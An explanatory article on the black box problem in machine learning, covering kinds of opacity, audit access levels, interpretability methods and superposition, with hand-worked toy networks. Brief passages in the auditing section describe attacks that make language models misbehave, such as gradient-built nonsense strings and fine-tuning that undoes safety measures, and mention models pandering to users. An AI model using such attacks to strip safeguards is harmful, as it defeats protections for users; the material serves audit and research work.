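# The black box problem in machine learning and the metaphors used for opaque AI systems

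## Trained models, explanations and metaphors

The black box problem is the difficulty of explaining why a machine-learning model produces its outputs, even for people who can inspect every number in the model. Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programmers let a computer derive a procedure for a task from examples instead of writing the procedure themselves. These systems now read X-ray images, predict the shapes of proteins and answer the public's questions in chat windows. Yet Beisbart (2026) observes in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* that even computer scientists struggle to understand why such a system produces a certain output for a given input.

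*Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) lists several problems that arise when people do not understand how a machine works. Users hesitate to give it control. Engineers may be unable to correct its faults quickly, and regulators cannot determine whether it processes personal data fairly. Scientists also struggle to judge how closely an artificial network resembles a brain.

### Programs and trained models

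In the older way of screening a bank's loan applications by computer, a programmer writes the rules, such as refusing anyone whose income is below a certain sum or who missed a payment in the past two years. When the program rejects an applicant, someone who can read code can find the line responsible and ask its author what it was for.

With machine learning, the bank instead collects records of past applicants (income, age, home address, whether they repaid) and runs a training procedure to find how the other details relate to repayment. Zednik, who takes the loan case from earlier work by Tomsett and colleagues, points out that the developers still choose the general form of the model, the training procedure and the data, but usually not the particular numbers the model ends up with. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the company's own language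 models similarly: its researchers "design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge".

Those numbers are the weights, or parameters, and the model is the mathematical function that they fix. Most of the models at issue are neural networks. A neuron in such a network is a small calculation that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function, commonly one that replaces negative sums with zero. Neurons sit in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the layer before. Engineers call the layers between input and output "hidden", although nothing conceals them. *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville's textbook *Deep Learning* (2016), explains that they are called hidden because the training data do not show what they should output.

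Training sets the weights by repeated correction. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) describe the process for a network that sorts pictures of houses, cars, people and pets. The developers collect a large set of pictures and label each with its category. The untrained network gives every picture a score for each category, and the scores are mostly wrong. A formula measures the distance between these scores and the desired ones, and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that distance. The procedure repeats these steps a very large number of times.

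The arithmetic of a single correction is short. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, define the total error as

E = ½ Σ (y − d)²

where y is an actual output, d is the desired output, and the sum runs over all output neurons and all examples. Each weight w then changes by

Δw = −ε · ∂E/∂w

The derivative ∂E/∂w measures how fast the error rises as w rises, and ε is a small step size. For example, a model might multiply its input by a single weight, w = 0.2. If the input and the desired output are both 1, the output is 0.2, the error is 0.32 and the derivative is −0.8. With ε = 0.1, the weight rises by 0.08 to 0.28, and the error falls to about 0.26. In a layered network, the derivatives for the earlier layers depend on those for the later ones, so the procedure calculates them from the output backwards, which is why it is called back-propagation.

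### A network worked by hand

The following network has two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1, and two hidden neurons, h1 and h2. The expression max(0, z) equals z, or zero if z is negative.

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

output = h1 − 2·h2

There are only four possible cases.

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 − 2·0 = 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 − 2·0 = 1 |
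| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 − 2·0 = 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 − 2·1 = 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Logicians call this function "exclusive or". The network's method is also easy to explain. The hidden neuron h1 counts the ones, h2 switches on only when both inputs are 1, and the final step uses h2 to cancel the count in that case. The hidden neurons are necessary because a model that only weights and adds the two inputs cannot let the value of one change the effect of the other. The textbook chapter shows that the best such model outputs 0.5 in every case.

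Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville chose these weights themselves. They warn that training would usually not find such clean whole numbers, and that its result depends on the starting weights. Quite different numbers can produce the same function. If h1 = max(0, 2.5·x1 + 2.5·x2), h2 = max(0, 0.8·x1 + 0.8·x2 − 0.8) and the output is 0.4·h1 − 2.5·h2, all four answers stay the same, but few readers would see at a glance what the network does. A network can also get the same four answers by adding h1 = max(0, x1 − x2) and h2 = max(0, x2 − x1). This version measures the difference between the inputs instead of counting, and nobody could tell it from the counting network by the four answers alone.

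Networks that get their weights from training can be readable, at least when they are small. Rumelhart and colleagues trained one with six inputs, each on or off, and two hidden neurons to detect whether a pattern was the same read from either end. The weights began as random numbers between −0.3 and 0.3, and training took 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible patterns. The researchers could then read the network's solution, which nobody had programmed, from its weights. In each hidden neuron, the weights on mirror-image positions were equal in size and opposite in sign, so a symmetrical pattern cancelled to zero, both hidden neurons stayed off and the output came on. The sizes were in the ratio 1:2:4, which ensured that no asymmetrical pattern could cancel.

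Their other example was a network that stored the relationships in two family trees, one English and one Italian. Each of the 24 people had a separate input unit, and the network received no other information about them. After training, one hidden neuron mainly separated the English from the Italians, another encoded a person's generation, and another the branch of the family. Properties of the input that a network represents internally in this way are called features. To make the weights easier to interpret, the researchers had shrunk every weight by 0.2 per cent after each change, so that only the useful ones stayed large.

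### The problem stated

The black box problem arises when this kind of reading fails. Developers typically have all the weights of their model. They can run it, copy it and print out each multiplication that led to a particular answer, but the printout does not explain the answer because it doesn't show what any part of the calculation is for. Zednik gives two reasons why the numbers do not help. The weights interact non-linearly, so the effect of one depends on the others, and the abstract properties that a deep network represents often do not correspond to individual weights. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), the technical paper behind OpenAI's article, describes a similar problem with neurons, which activate in patterns that match no concept a human would recognise. Size adds to the difficulty, as the largest networks have billions of weights. The *International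 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, lists the fact that the inner workings of models "remain poorly understood" among the technical obstacles to managing AI risks.

### What "why" can mean

Suppose the bank's model refuses an applicant and she asks why. She may want to know how the model computed the refusal, meaning which of her details lowered the score and through what intermediate steps. If her home address lowered it most, she may then ask why training produced a model that counts such an address against people. The answer lies outside the model, in the records of past borrowers, the error formula and the starting weights. Perhaps a factory closed in her district and many of its workers defaulted. Neither explanation settles whether the refusal was justified, that is, whether a bank should turn away a person with a steady income because of what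 happened to her neighbours.

People can easily mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another. A bank that tells the applicant "the model learned this from 10 years of data" has described the model's training without explaining her own case. Zednik divides the questions differently, into what, why, how and where a system computes, adapting a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr. These questions suit people who study the system, but the applicant also needs to know whether the decision was justified.

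Legal writers tend to link explanation and justification more closely. In *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), an explanation identifies the main factors that led to a decision, and a justification includes that explanation but also shows that the decision was right and just. This seems correct for a loan refusal, which is hard to defend without knowing what it was based on. But some outputs can be justified without an explanation. When the inputs are 1 and 0, the answer 1 is right by the definition of "exclusive or", and anyone can check it without knowing whether the counting network or the subtracting network produced it. Nor does a complete explanation always justify a decision, since it may show that the decision was indefensible.

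### Transparency, interpretability and explanation

Transparency is the availability of information about a system, such as its weights, its training data and the purpose for which a company built it. This information may or may not bring understanding, but many authors use the word to imply that it does. Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) says that transparency connotes some understanding of the mechanism by which a model works. *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization* (2019) goes further and remarks that simply handing over all the parameters "appears to be cheating". That is a fair comment on what people hope for when they ask for transparency. But a company can supply information without providing understanding, and this is difficult to say when "transparency" means both.

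Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model itself works. Under the definition in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2023), it is a matter of degree, with "black box" as the name for the low end of the scale, and it depends on the person judging, who has only the model to work from. Models with few non-zero weights and few input properties tend to be more interpretable. The term is also used in other ways. OpenAI applies it to the methods researchers use to understand models, and *Explainable Machine Learning for Scientific Insights and Discoveries* (2019) applies it to the model together with its data.

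An explanation is an answer to a "why" question about an output. It may come from reading the model, as with the symmetry detector, or from a separate method applied after training, which makes it an after-the-fact explanation (often called "post-hoc"). Lipton phrases the aim of these methods as a question, "what else can the model tell me?", which leaves open whether they describe the model's workings. An explanation therefore has to meet two standards. People must be able to follow it, and it must be faithful, meaning that it accurately describes what the model does. Even for a tiny network, an explanation can meet the first standard and fail the second. For example, "It subtracts one input from the other and checks whether anything is left" is easy to follow and predicts all four answers correctly, but it accurately describes only the subtracting network, not the counting one.

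### Metaphors and their implications

A metaphor describes one thing, the target, in terms of a familiar thing, the source. Its implications are the beliefs about the target that people carry over from the source. When somebody complains of a flood of email, the source is water and the target is messages. The metaphor correctly implies that messages arrive faster than she can deal with them. But it also wrongly implies that nobody is responsible for them and that she can only block them, when her colleagues might send fewer if she asked. A person who thinks of email as a flood will look for a filter first, even though nobody has given her an argument for one.

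Many technical terms in machine learning are metaphors. "Neuron" comes from biology, though the textbook chapter advises readers to think of neural networks as machines for approximating functions rather than as models of the brain. LeCun and colleagues liken weights to knobs. The comparison fits in that each weight can be adjusted, but a radio knob has a known effect and is turned by a person. "Opaque" and "transparent" come from sight. Zednik traces this usage to a "metaphorical intuition" that one can explain a system by looking inside it, and he notes that nothing in ordinary computer hardware literally prevents anyone from looking.

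An account of opacity has to examine the metaphors as well as the machines. The term "black box", which is older than machine learning, suggests a container with hidden contents and implies that opening it would be enough to explain the system. A legislator who reasons from that picture may order a bank to open the box. The bank can comply by handing over a file of model weights, which won't help an applicant it refused understand the decision.

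## Kinds of opacity: what is hidden, and from whom

Opacity is a lack of relevant knowledge. People can lack the same knowledge because a company keeps it from them, because they never learned to read it, or because there is more of it than anyone can take in. A remedy for one of these problems often does nothing for the others. For example, a file of model weights is no use to an applicant refused by a bank, but it might be useful to a rival bank's engineers. Anyone who calls a system opaque therefore needs to say what knowledge is missing and who lacks it.

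### Secrecy, lack of training and scale

Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in 2016, and much of the later literature builds on her division. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, summarise the three as corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and scale and complexity.

Suppose the bank bought its scoring model from a vendor that refuses to release it. This is opacity through secrecy, and disclosure would end it. If the vendor then publishes the code, the applicant may still be unable to read it without training or, more realistically, an expert's help. But if the model is a large neural network, the expert may understand it little better than she does. Burrell attributes this last kind of opacity to a mismatch between the way people reason and the high-dimensional optimisation typical of machine learning. Each weight is one dimension,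 so training a model with a million weights means searching a million dimensions for a point where the error is low. Ordinary error formulas do not favour points that a person could describe in words.

There is no sharp boundary between opacity caused by people's lack of training and opacity caused by a system's scale. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, point out that people with all the necessary skills may still fail to understand a system because it has too many weights and connections for them to work through. Some developers also retrain their models within weeks or months, so a new version may replace the one reviewers are studying before they finish. Wood and Rebera call this opacity in practice and distinguish it from opacity in principle, where no human is in a position to understand the system at all. They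 hold that virtually every system trained on a large dataset is opaque in both senses. One of their reasons is that training sets part of the program without a human necessarily overseeing the process. That seems too weak for the conclusion, since it shows only that nobody understood the program in advance, not that nobody ever could. Nobody chose the weights of the symmetry detector that Rumelhart and colleagues trained, but the researchers could still read its method afterwards.

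Programs that people wrote line by line can also be too large to understand. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* that a hand-coded system may contain thousands of intersecting rules, more than a human mind can handle. Even a single clear rule may have effects that are not obvious from its wording. They give the example of a rule that refuses benefits to anyone continuously unemployed for more than six months, which may discriminate against women who take maternity leave. An official who understood the rule's wording could still miss this without checking whom it excludes.

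### What a person would have to know

*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) gives a more exact definition of opacity, written with computer simulations in mind. A process is epistemically opaque ("epistemic" means having to do with knowledge) to a person X at a time t if X does not know, at t, all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is *essentially* epistemically opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all. Zednik suggests that an element might be a step between input and output, and that it is relevant if X can cite it to explain another step or the final result.

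The definition makes opacity a relation between a process, a person and a time. A model can therefore become less opaque to its developers without changing. Humphreys thinks that most simulations are essentially opaque to humans, because the computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand. Zednik thinks that understanding them is practically rather than logically impossible. The limits are time, money and computing power, so tools that help people use these more efficiently could reduce the opacity.

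Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that Humphreys never settles what a relevant element is. One might divide a climate simulation into large steps, each of which computes the state of the climate at a certain date. Scientists can know the result of every step, so the simulation would not be opaque to them. One might also divide it into a vast number of single additions. Nobody can know all of those, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant.

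Durán and Formanek tried to improve the definition in 2018. As Beisbart explains their version, a process such as a simulation is opaque if nobody can check by hand that it is correct. Beisbart finds this too narrow, and trained networks support his objection, since a printout of correct multiplications may still not explain a refusal. He proposes instead that a method is more opaque the harder it is for people to know and understand why its outcomes arise. His definition fits the black box problem better, though opacity in this sense is harder to test for.

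Beisbart also sees a danger in tying opacity to particular people. If relevance depends on what a person wants to know, a process stops being opaque to her as soon as she loses interest. One way to avoid this is to base relevance on what her role requires her to know.

In rough outline, Zednik's account of the loan model distinguishes people by their roles, using a list from Tomsett and colleagues. A teller who enters an applicant's details needs to know what type of value goes into each field and which output to pass on, but doesn't need to know about the weights. The engineers who maintain the system need to know about the variables between input and output, because those are what they can change. Office staff use the output to decide on the loan, and their decision affects the applicant. Past borrowers also have a stake, since their records are in the training data. Examiners, such as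 regulators, must establish whether the system complies with the rules on privacy, discrimination and fraud.

No single disclosure could serve all these people. An explanation that mentions income and home address may suit the applicant but be useless to an engineer looking for a fault. Greif notes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that writers sometimes treat transparency as a property of AI systems and sometimes as a matter of what people can know. A law that only requires a system to "be transparent" treats transparency as a property of the system and doesn't specify who is supposed to benefit.

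### Algorithm, code and run

Even when nothing is kept secret, a skilled engineer can lack knowledge of different parts of a system. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel (2020) sets aside secrecy and lack of training and distinguishes three forms of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which the system turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the input data.

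An engineer at the bank may know that the program adds up weighted details about an applicant and compares the total with a threshold, but not how the code does this. Even if she knows both, she may be unable to explain a particular refusal because she doesn't know that a teller typed the wrong date of birth or that a server was running last year's version of the program.

Machine learning involves at least two algorithms, the one that trains the model and the one that the model learns. Developers of neural networks thoroughly understand back-propagation, which does the training, but they usually don't know the learned algorithm. For example, they may not know whether a network that computes "exclusive or" counts its inputs or subtracts them. Creel gives an example from the Large Hadron Collider, where software discards all but about 100 of the 600 million particle collisions detected every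 second. Physicists there have considered using deep learning for the sorting, but some object that they could not reconstruct why the new software kept one collision and discarded another.

Hand-written programs can lose functional transparency too. Climate modellers combine separate models of oceans, clouds, ice and vegetation, and add local patches, or "kludges", that have no basis in climate theory but make the parts work together. As these patches accumulate, the algorithm on paper may no longer describe what the program does.

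Creel also rejects Humphreys' emphasis on speed. Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer runs too fast for anyone to follow, but people can examine it as soon as it finishes.

### Four systems compared

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is an algorithm that US courts use to estimate how likely a person is to reoffend. Doboszewski and Elder, drawing on work by Cynthia Rudin, describe it as a black box because it is proprietary, and add that its documentation indicates it is not too complex to understand. The company's staff may therefore know how it works, while defendants, their lawyers and the judge do not. Disclosing the formula would help a great deal, because an expert for the defence could recalculate the score and might discover that a clerk had entered a wrong detail. The defendant would probably need the expert to explain the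 result. But neither of them could learn from the formula alone why the factors have the weights they do, or whether a court should be using them.

The opposite case would be a published linear formula with a thousand variables:

score = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + w1000·x1000

Here nobody is hiding anything. A clerk who took ten seconds over each multiplication could do them all in under three hours, and a computer could list the ten terms that lowered an applicant's score most. By Humphreys' definition the formula may be opaque to a reader today, but it is not essentially opaque, because nothing in human nature prevents her from learning a thousand numbers. Her difficulty is that she cannot keep them all in mind together, and single weights can mislead her. For example, the variables might include monthly income in hundreds of pounds, m, with a weight of 5, and annual income in thousands of pounds,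 a, with a weight of −3. On its own, the weight of −3 suggests that the formula penalises high earners. But for someone with a steady income a is always 1.2·m, so the two terms together come to

5m − 3a = 5m − 3.6m = 1.4m

and a higher income raises the score. With hundreds of overlapping variables, the reader would have to untangle many such combinations at once. Further disclosure cannot help her, since the formula is already public. She needs a good summary, or the bank needs a shorter formula.

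Most people use language models through a company's website or programming interface, which takes in text and returns text. An outside researcher with only this access lacks the weights, the code and the training data. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a company may also filter the inputs or outputs, and someone who sees only the final text cannot examine these filters apart from the model. The company's engineers have all of this information, but the model is so large that they cannot explain how the weights produce the text either. Getting the weights would help the outside researcher by bringing her closer to the engineers' position, but she would still be unable to explain most of the model's answers.

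Some developers publish the weights of their language models. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run such a model privately, record exactly what went in and came out, inspect the neurons and train the model further. Rystrøm and colleagues mention that public bodies can use an open-weight model on sensitive data that they could not give to a proprietary one. But publishing the weights does little to help a member of the public find out why the model gave her a certain answer, and the developer may still keep the training data secret. Anyone who has the weights can also try to remove the model's safety measures. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which further training on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety measures.

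*Seeing without knowing* criticises the assumption that seeing a system means knowing how it works and being able to govern it. Of these four cases, the assumption plainly fails for the published language model and comes closest to being true for COMPAS, where an expert who saw the formula could probably understand it.

### What auditors need to see

A company can open its system to auditors without opening it to the public. Auditors carry out structured evaluations of the system's risks and can accept a duty of confidentiality. What they can establish depends on what the company lets them see. Casper and colleagues distinguish several kinds of access, partly using terms from software testing.

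| Access | What auditors receive | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for any inputs they choose | Standard tests and searches for harmful outputs |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as output probabilities or the activity of certain neurons | Searches guided by this information |
| White-box | The whole model, including weights and neuron activity, and the ability to train it further | Stronger attacks, mechanistic interpretability and tests for dormant abilities |
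| Outside-the-box | Code, documentation, training data and the results of internal tests | Checks on the data and on the developer's decisions |

Outside-the-box access concerns how the model was made rather than the model itself, so auditors can have it alongside any of the other kinds of access.

As far as the public knew in January 2024, developers of the leading proprietary systems had given outside auditors only black-box access and a few documents. Casper and colleagues argue that this is not enough for a rigorous audit. Auditors can prove that a fault exists by finding a query that triggers it, but without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee that a fault is absent. There are far too many possible inputs to try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter and can miss faults that appear only in unusual circumstances. A developer who knows the test questions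 in advance can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

Auditors who have the weights can replace some of this guesswork with calculation. Training uses derivatives to adjust the weights, and an auditor can similarly calculate derivatives for the pixels of a picture to find small changes that make the model fail. The technique is harder to use on text, because words do not vary continuously as pixels do, but researchers have used it to construct strings of apparent nonsense that make language models misbehave. A human tester would be unlikely to think of these strings.

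The advantage of having a model's weights is less clear for language models than for image models. Casper and colleagues concede that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive. They also report that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using the weights of an open model, then tried them on the closed ones. This shows that weights are useful, but also that auditors can sometimes manage with those of a different model, though they cannot count on every fault carrying over.

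Casper and colleagues also describe a kind of evidence that queries cannot supply. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a language model adapts its answers to please conservative or liberal users. With black-box access, she can only look for signs of pandering in its answers. With white-box access, she can train a classifier to detect from the model's internal activity which political views the user has revealed. If the classifier fails, this is stronger evidence that the model will not pander in this way, though a better classifier might have found what this one missed. If it succeeds, this shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it in its answers.

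Some problems are easiest to find in the development records. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful, sexual and child-abuse content that others had overlooked. The bank's regulator would likewise need to see the records of past borrowers.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any informative audit needs at least black-box access. Such access yields concrete evidence about the specific system, works whatever the system's internal design, and avoids some of the risks of stronger access. The paper also claims that the results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice, but this holds at most for the inputs the auditors tried and the version they tested. Its main conclusion is still compatible with that of Casper and colleagues, since it treats black-box access as necessary and leaves open when auditors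 need more. An auditor can find out whether the bank refuses women more often than men with similar finances using only the model's outputs for suitable inputs, but outputs alone will rarely be enough to find out what causes the difference and how to correct it.

Developers have serious reasons to resist giving auditors deeper access. Their weights and methods are valuable trade secrets, a leak could give a dangerous model to people who would misuse it, and hosting auditors costs money. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can analyse a model without taking a copy of it. A company could keep the weights on its servers and let auditors run their own analyses through an interface. It could also give them a mock model on which to develop their tests, and then run the finished tests on the real one. Auditors who need unrestricted access could work in a secure room on the company's premises.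 The International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs over 300 inspectors, already inspects nuclear facilities on site, and financial auditors routinely see confidential information under non-disclosure clauses and conflict-of-interest rules.

These replies deal better with secrecy than with cost. Casper and colleagues acknowledge the expense of on-site work, but mainly answer that other industries accept it. The technical solution is also incomplete. Auditors might be able to reconstruct the weights from certain results, such as the products of weights and neuron activity, and designing an interface that is both flexible and secure remains an open research problem. The paper therefore proposes a procedure for developers to contest particular requests. Casper and colleagues argue more convincingly that secrets can also leak through a company's own employees, whom competitors regularly try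 to recruit.

Even with safeguards against leaks, developers would have other reasons to refuse auditors access. An audit may expose poor performance or careless risk management, which could damage a company's reputation and make it legally liable. In 2021 Google, while lobbying the European Union over its draft AI Act, claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, and they expect developers to keep restricting access unless the law requires more. They do not claim that access would be enough. Auditors may have conflicts of interest, and even with access to all of a network's weights, researchers have so far thoroughly analyzed only how networks perform simple tasks.

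## Why a network is hard to explain when every number is visible

Even when a company shares its model's weights, code and training data, people with all the necessary skills still face several difficulties in explaining how the model works. These difficulties have different causes, and networks small enough to work through by hand show how most of them arise.

### Size and the missing design

Reading all the weights of a 32-billion-weight model at one a second, nonstop, would take about 1,000 years. Size alone does not make something hard to explain, though. A country's telephone directory is also too long to read, but each entry means something by itself. A single weight has no such meaning, because a network such as the counting network can give the same answers with quite different weights, so the size of a weight does not show how much it matters.

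A long computer program is also hard to read, but a programmer divided it into parts and usually named them after their purposes. Even if the design document is lost, an engineer can assume there was a design and try to recover it. Training leaves no design to recover. The error formula only compares the network's outputs with the desired ones, so a tangled network that gives the right answers has the same error as a tidy one.

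Training also reinforces any regularity that lowers the error, including ones no designer would have chosen. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites image models that recognised elephants by the texture of their hide rather than their shape, and fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Someone who searched such a model for the part that detects fins might not find one, because the model may never have learned to detect them.

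Without a design, a network's parts are also unclear. Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering as breaking a system into simpler parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposals. A mechanic can take an engine apart at visible joints, but the visible parts of a network are hard to assign functions to. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and so do attention heads, the components of a language model that carry information from one word to another. Whole layers are too coarse, and some research suggests that a single representation can span several layers.

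### Inputs that interact

In a linear formula, raising one input by a given amount always changes the result by the same amount. But in "exclusive or", raising x1 from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1 if x2 is 0 and lowers it by 1 if x2 is 1. The average effect of x1 is zero, although the output depends on it in every case.

The cause is the function max(0, z), which switches a neuron off when its sum is negative. Let s stand for x1 + x2 in the counting network. When s is between 0 and 1, the neuron h2 is off, and

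output = s

When s is above 1, h2 is on, and

output = s − 2(s − 1) = 2 − s

With the same weights, a higher input can raise a network's output in one case and lower it in another, because each pattern of neurons switched on and off has its own linear formula. Two hidden neurons allow at most four patterns, while 1,000 allow up to 2^1000, a number with 302 digits, though many of those patterns may never occur.

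Interactions between inputs make it hard to say how much each one contributed to a decision. A bank's model might count a short employment record against a 50-year-old but not against a 22-year-old, so the record has no single effect that holds for every applicant. Or the model might reject only people who have both a short record and a large existing loan. An applicant with both could reverse the rejection by changing either one. Each factor seems responsible for the whole rejection, and any division of responsibility between them, such as half each, is a convention.

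If a model uses 30 yes-or-no inputs, the effect of one input could in theory differ for each of the more than 500 million (2^29) combinations of the others. Real models are probably much more regular than that, but someone still has to find the regularities.

### Different mechanisms with the same answers

The subtracting network adds max(0, x1 − x2) and max(0, x2 − x1). It gives the same outputs as the counting network on all four cases of "exclusive or", but different outputs on some other inputs.

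| x1 | x2 | Counting network | Subtracting network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

A tester could easily miss the disagreement, because the two networks differ only when both inputs are strictly between 0 and 1. She could hold x2 at 0, try 1,000 values of x1 between 0 and 1, do the same with x2 at 1, and find no difference.

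If the training data contain only the four standard cases, nothing in them favours counting over subtracting, and which method the network learns may depend on accidents such as the starting weights. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman pointed out that many different models can fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. A related term is underspecification, which means that the data and the error formula do not determine which of several equally successful models training will produce. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues treat it as a problem for the credibility of the whole field.

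A bank could train two models that predict past defaults equally well, one relying mostly on income and the other on home address. They might disagree about a well-paid applicant from a poor district. If the bank uses the address model and refuses her, it can truthfully tell her that her address led to the refusal. But it cannot say that its records required the refusal, because the other model fits them just as well and would have approved her.

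Anyone who has the weights can tell the counting network from the subtracting one, so multiplicity of models is mainly a problem for people who see only the outputs. But people who can see inside face a similar problem.

### Several explanations of one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined whether the tests used in mechanistic interpretability single out one explanation of a given network. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or". The network was small enough for a computer to try every possible circuit, meaning every subset of the neurons and connections that links inputs to outputs.

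One common strategy is to find a circuit, a part of the network that gives the right answers on its own, and then interpret it. One study tried this on a tiny network and found 85 circuits that still gave perfect answers when everything else was deleted. The researchers then tried to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", whose values matched the neuron's activity. Each circuit allowed about 536 complete readings on average, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations of the same network.

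Researchers can also start from an algorithm and look for it in the network. One algorithm for "exclusive or" checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and outputs 1 only if the first is true and the second is false. To test whether certain neurons carry out the second check, a researcher gives them the activity they would have had on a different input. If they do carry it out, the network's output should change exactly as the algorithm's does when she replaces the result of that check with its result on the same different input. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms and found 159 ways of matching one or the other to the network's neurons that passed this test perfectly, including at least one for each algorithm.

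Larger networks had more explanations. When the researchers increased the neurons in each hidden layer from two to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but adding gates beyond four made no further significant difference. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

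These counts are high partly because the tests are lenient. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even if they describe the same algorithm and differ only in which neurons carry it out. A circuit also passes if it works in isolation, whether or not the full network depends on it. They suggest stricter criteria that would also require a justification for leaving out the other components. They doubt that a preference for simplicity would be enough, since it could mean rejecting a completely different explanation just because it involves one more neuron.

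Researchers also disagree about whether an explanation needs to be unique. A network has only one full arithmetic description, but it can have several simplified ones. On a pragmatic view, a simplified account is good enough if it lets engineers predict and change the network's behaviour. Physicists accept something similar, since the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics use different quantities but make identical predictions. This view suits an engineer who wants to correct a fault. It is less satisfactory for a regulator who wants to know whether a loan model infers applicants' ethnicity as an intermediate step, because two accounts could predict the same decisions but differ on that step.

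Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks differ drastically from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should show why. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) gives some sign that it persists, reporting that analysing circuits in language models can yield several distinct descriptions of the same behaviour, depending on how researchers do the analysis.

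### More features than neurons

One neuron in a well-known image model responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. To explain them, the superposition hypothesis proposes that a network can represent more features than it has neurons if features share neurons.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes small networks in which the researchers could observe this directly. One network was trained to compress five features, each a number between 0 and 1, into two hidden values and then restore the original five. The hidden values could be negative, unlike the outputs of the neurons described so far.

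Two hidden values define a point on a plane, and each feature has its own direction on that plane. Each active feature moves the point in its direction, and these movements add up. To estimate how active a feature is, the network computes how far the point lies along that feature's direction, adds a bias, and replaces negative results with zero.

A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, so a network that represents features as directions in a plane can store at most two without interference between them. When a network was trained on five features that were usually active, it gave the two most important ones a direction each and ignored the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network stored four features in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, with their directions spread out like the corners of a pentagon.

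In the pentagon, features A, B, C, D and E share a space, with their directions arranged in that order around a circle and 72° between neighbours. If only A is active, with a strength of 1, the measurement for each feature is the cosine of the angle between its direction and A's.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle from A | 0° | 72° | 144° | 216° | 288° |
| Measurement | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
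| Final output with a bias of −0.31 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Features B and E are absent, but each has a measurement of 0.31. This false signal is called interference. The bias removes it but lowers A's output to 0.69, which larger weights can bring back up to 1. The bias also removes any real signal weaker than 0.31. Negative interference does no harm here because the network turns it into zero, and *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) accordingly describes positive overlap between directions as the harmful kind.

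The method can fail when two features are active. Suppose A and C, which are 144° apart, both have a strength of 1. Each measurement is now the sum of two cosines.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution of A | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Contribution of C | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Measurement | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Final output with a bias of −0.31 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

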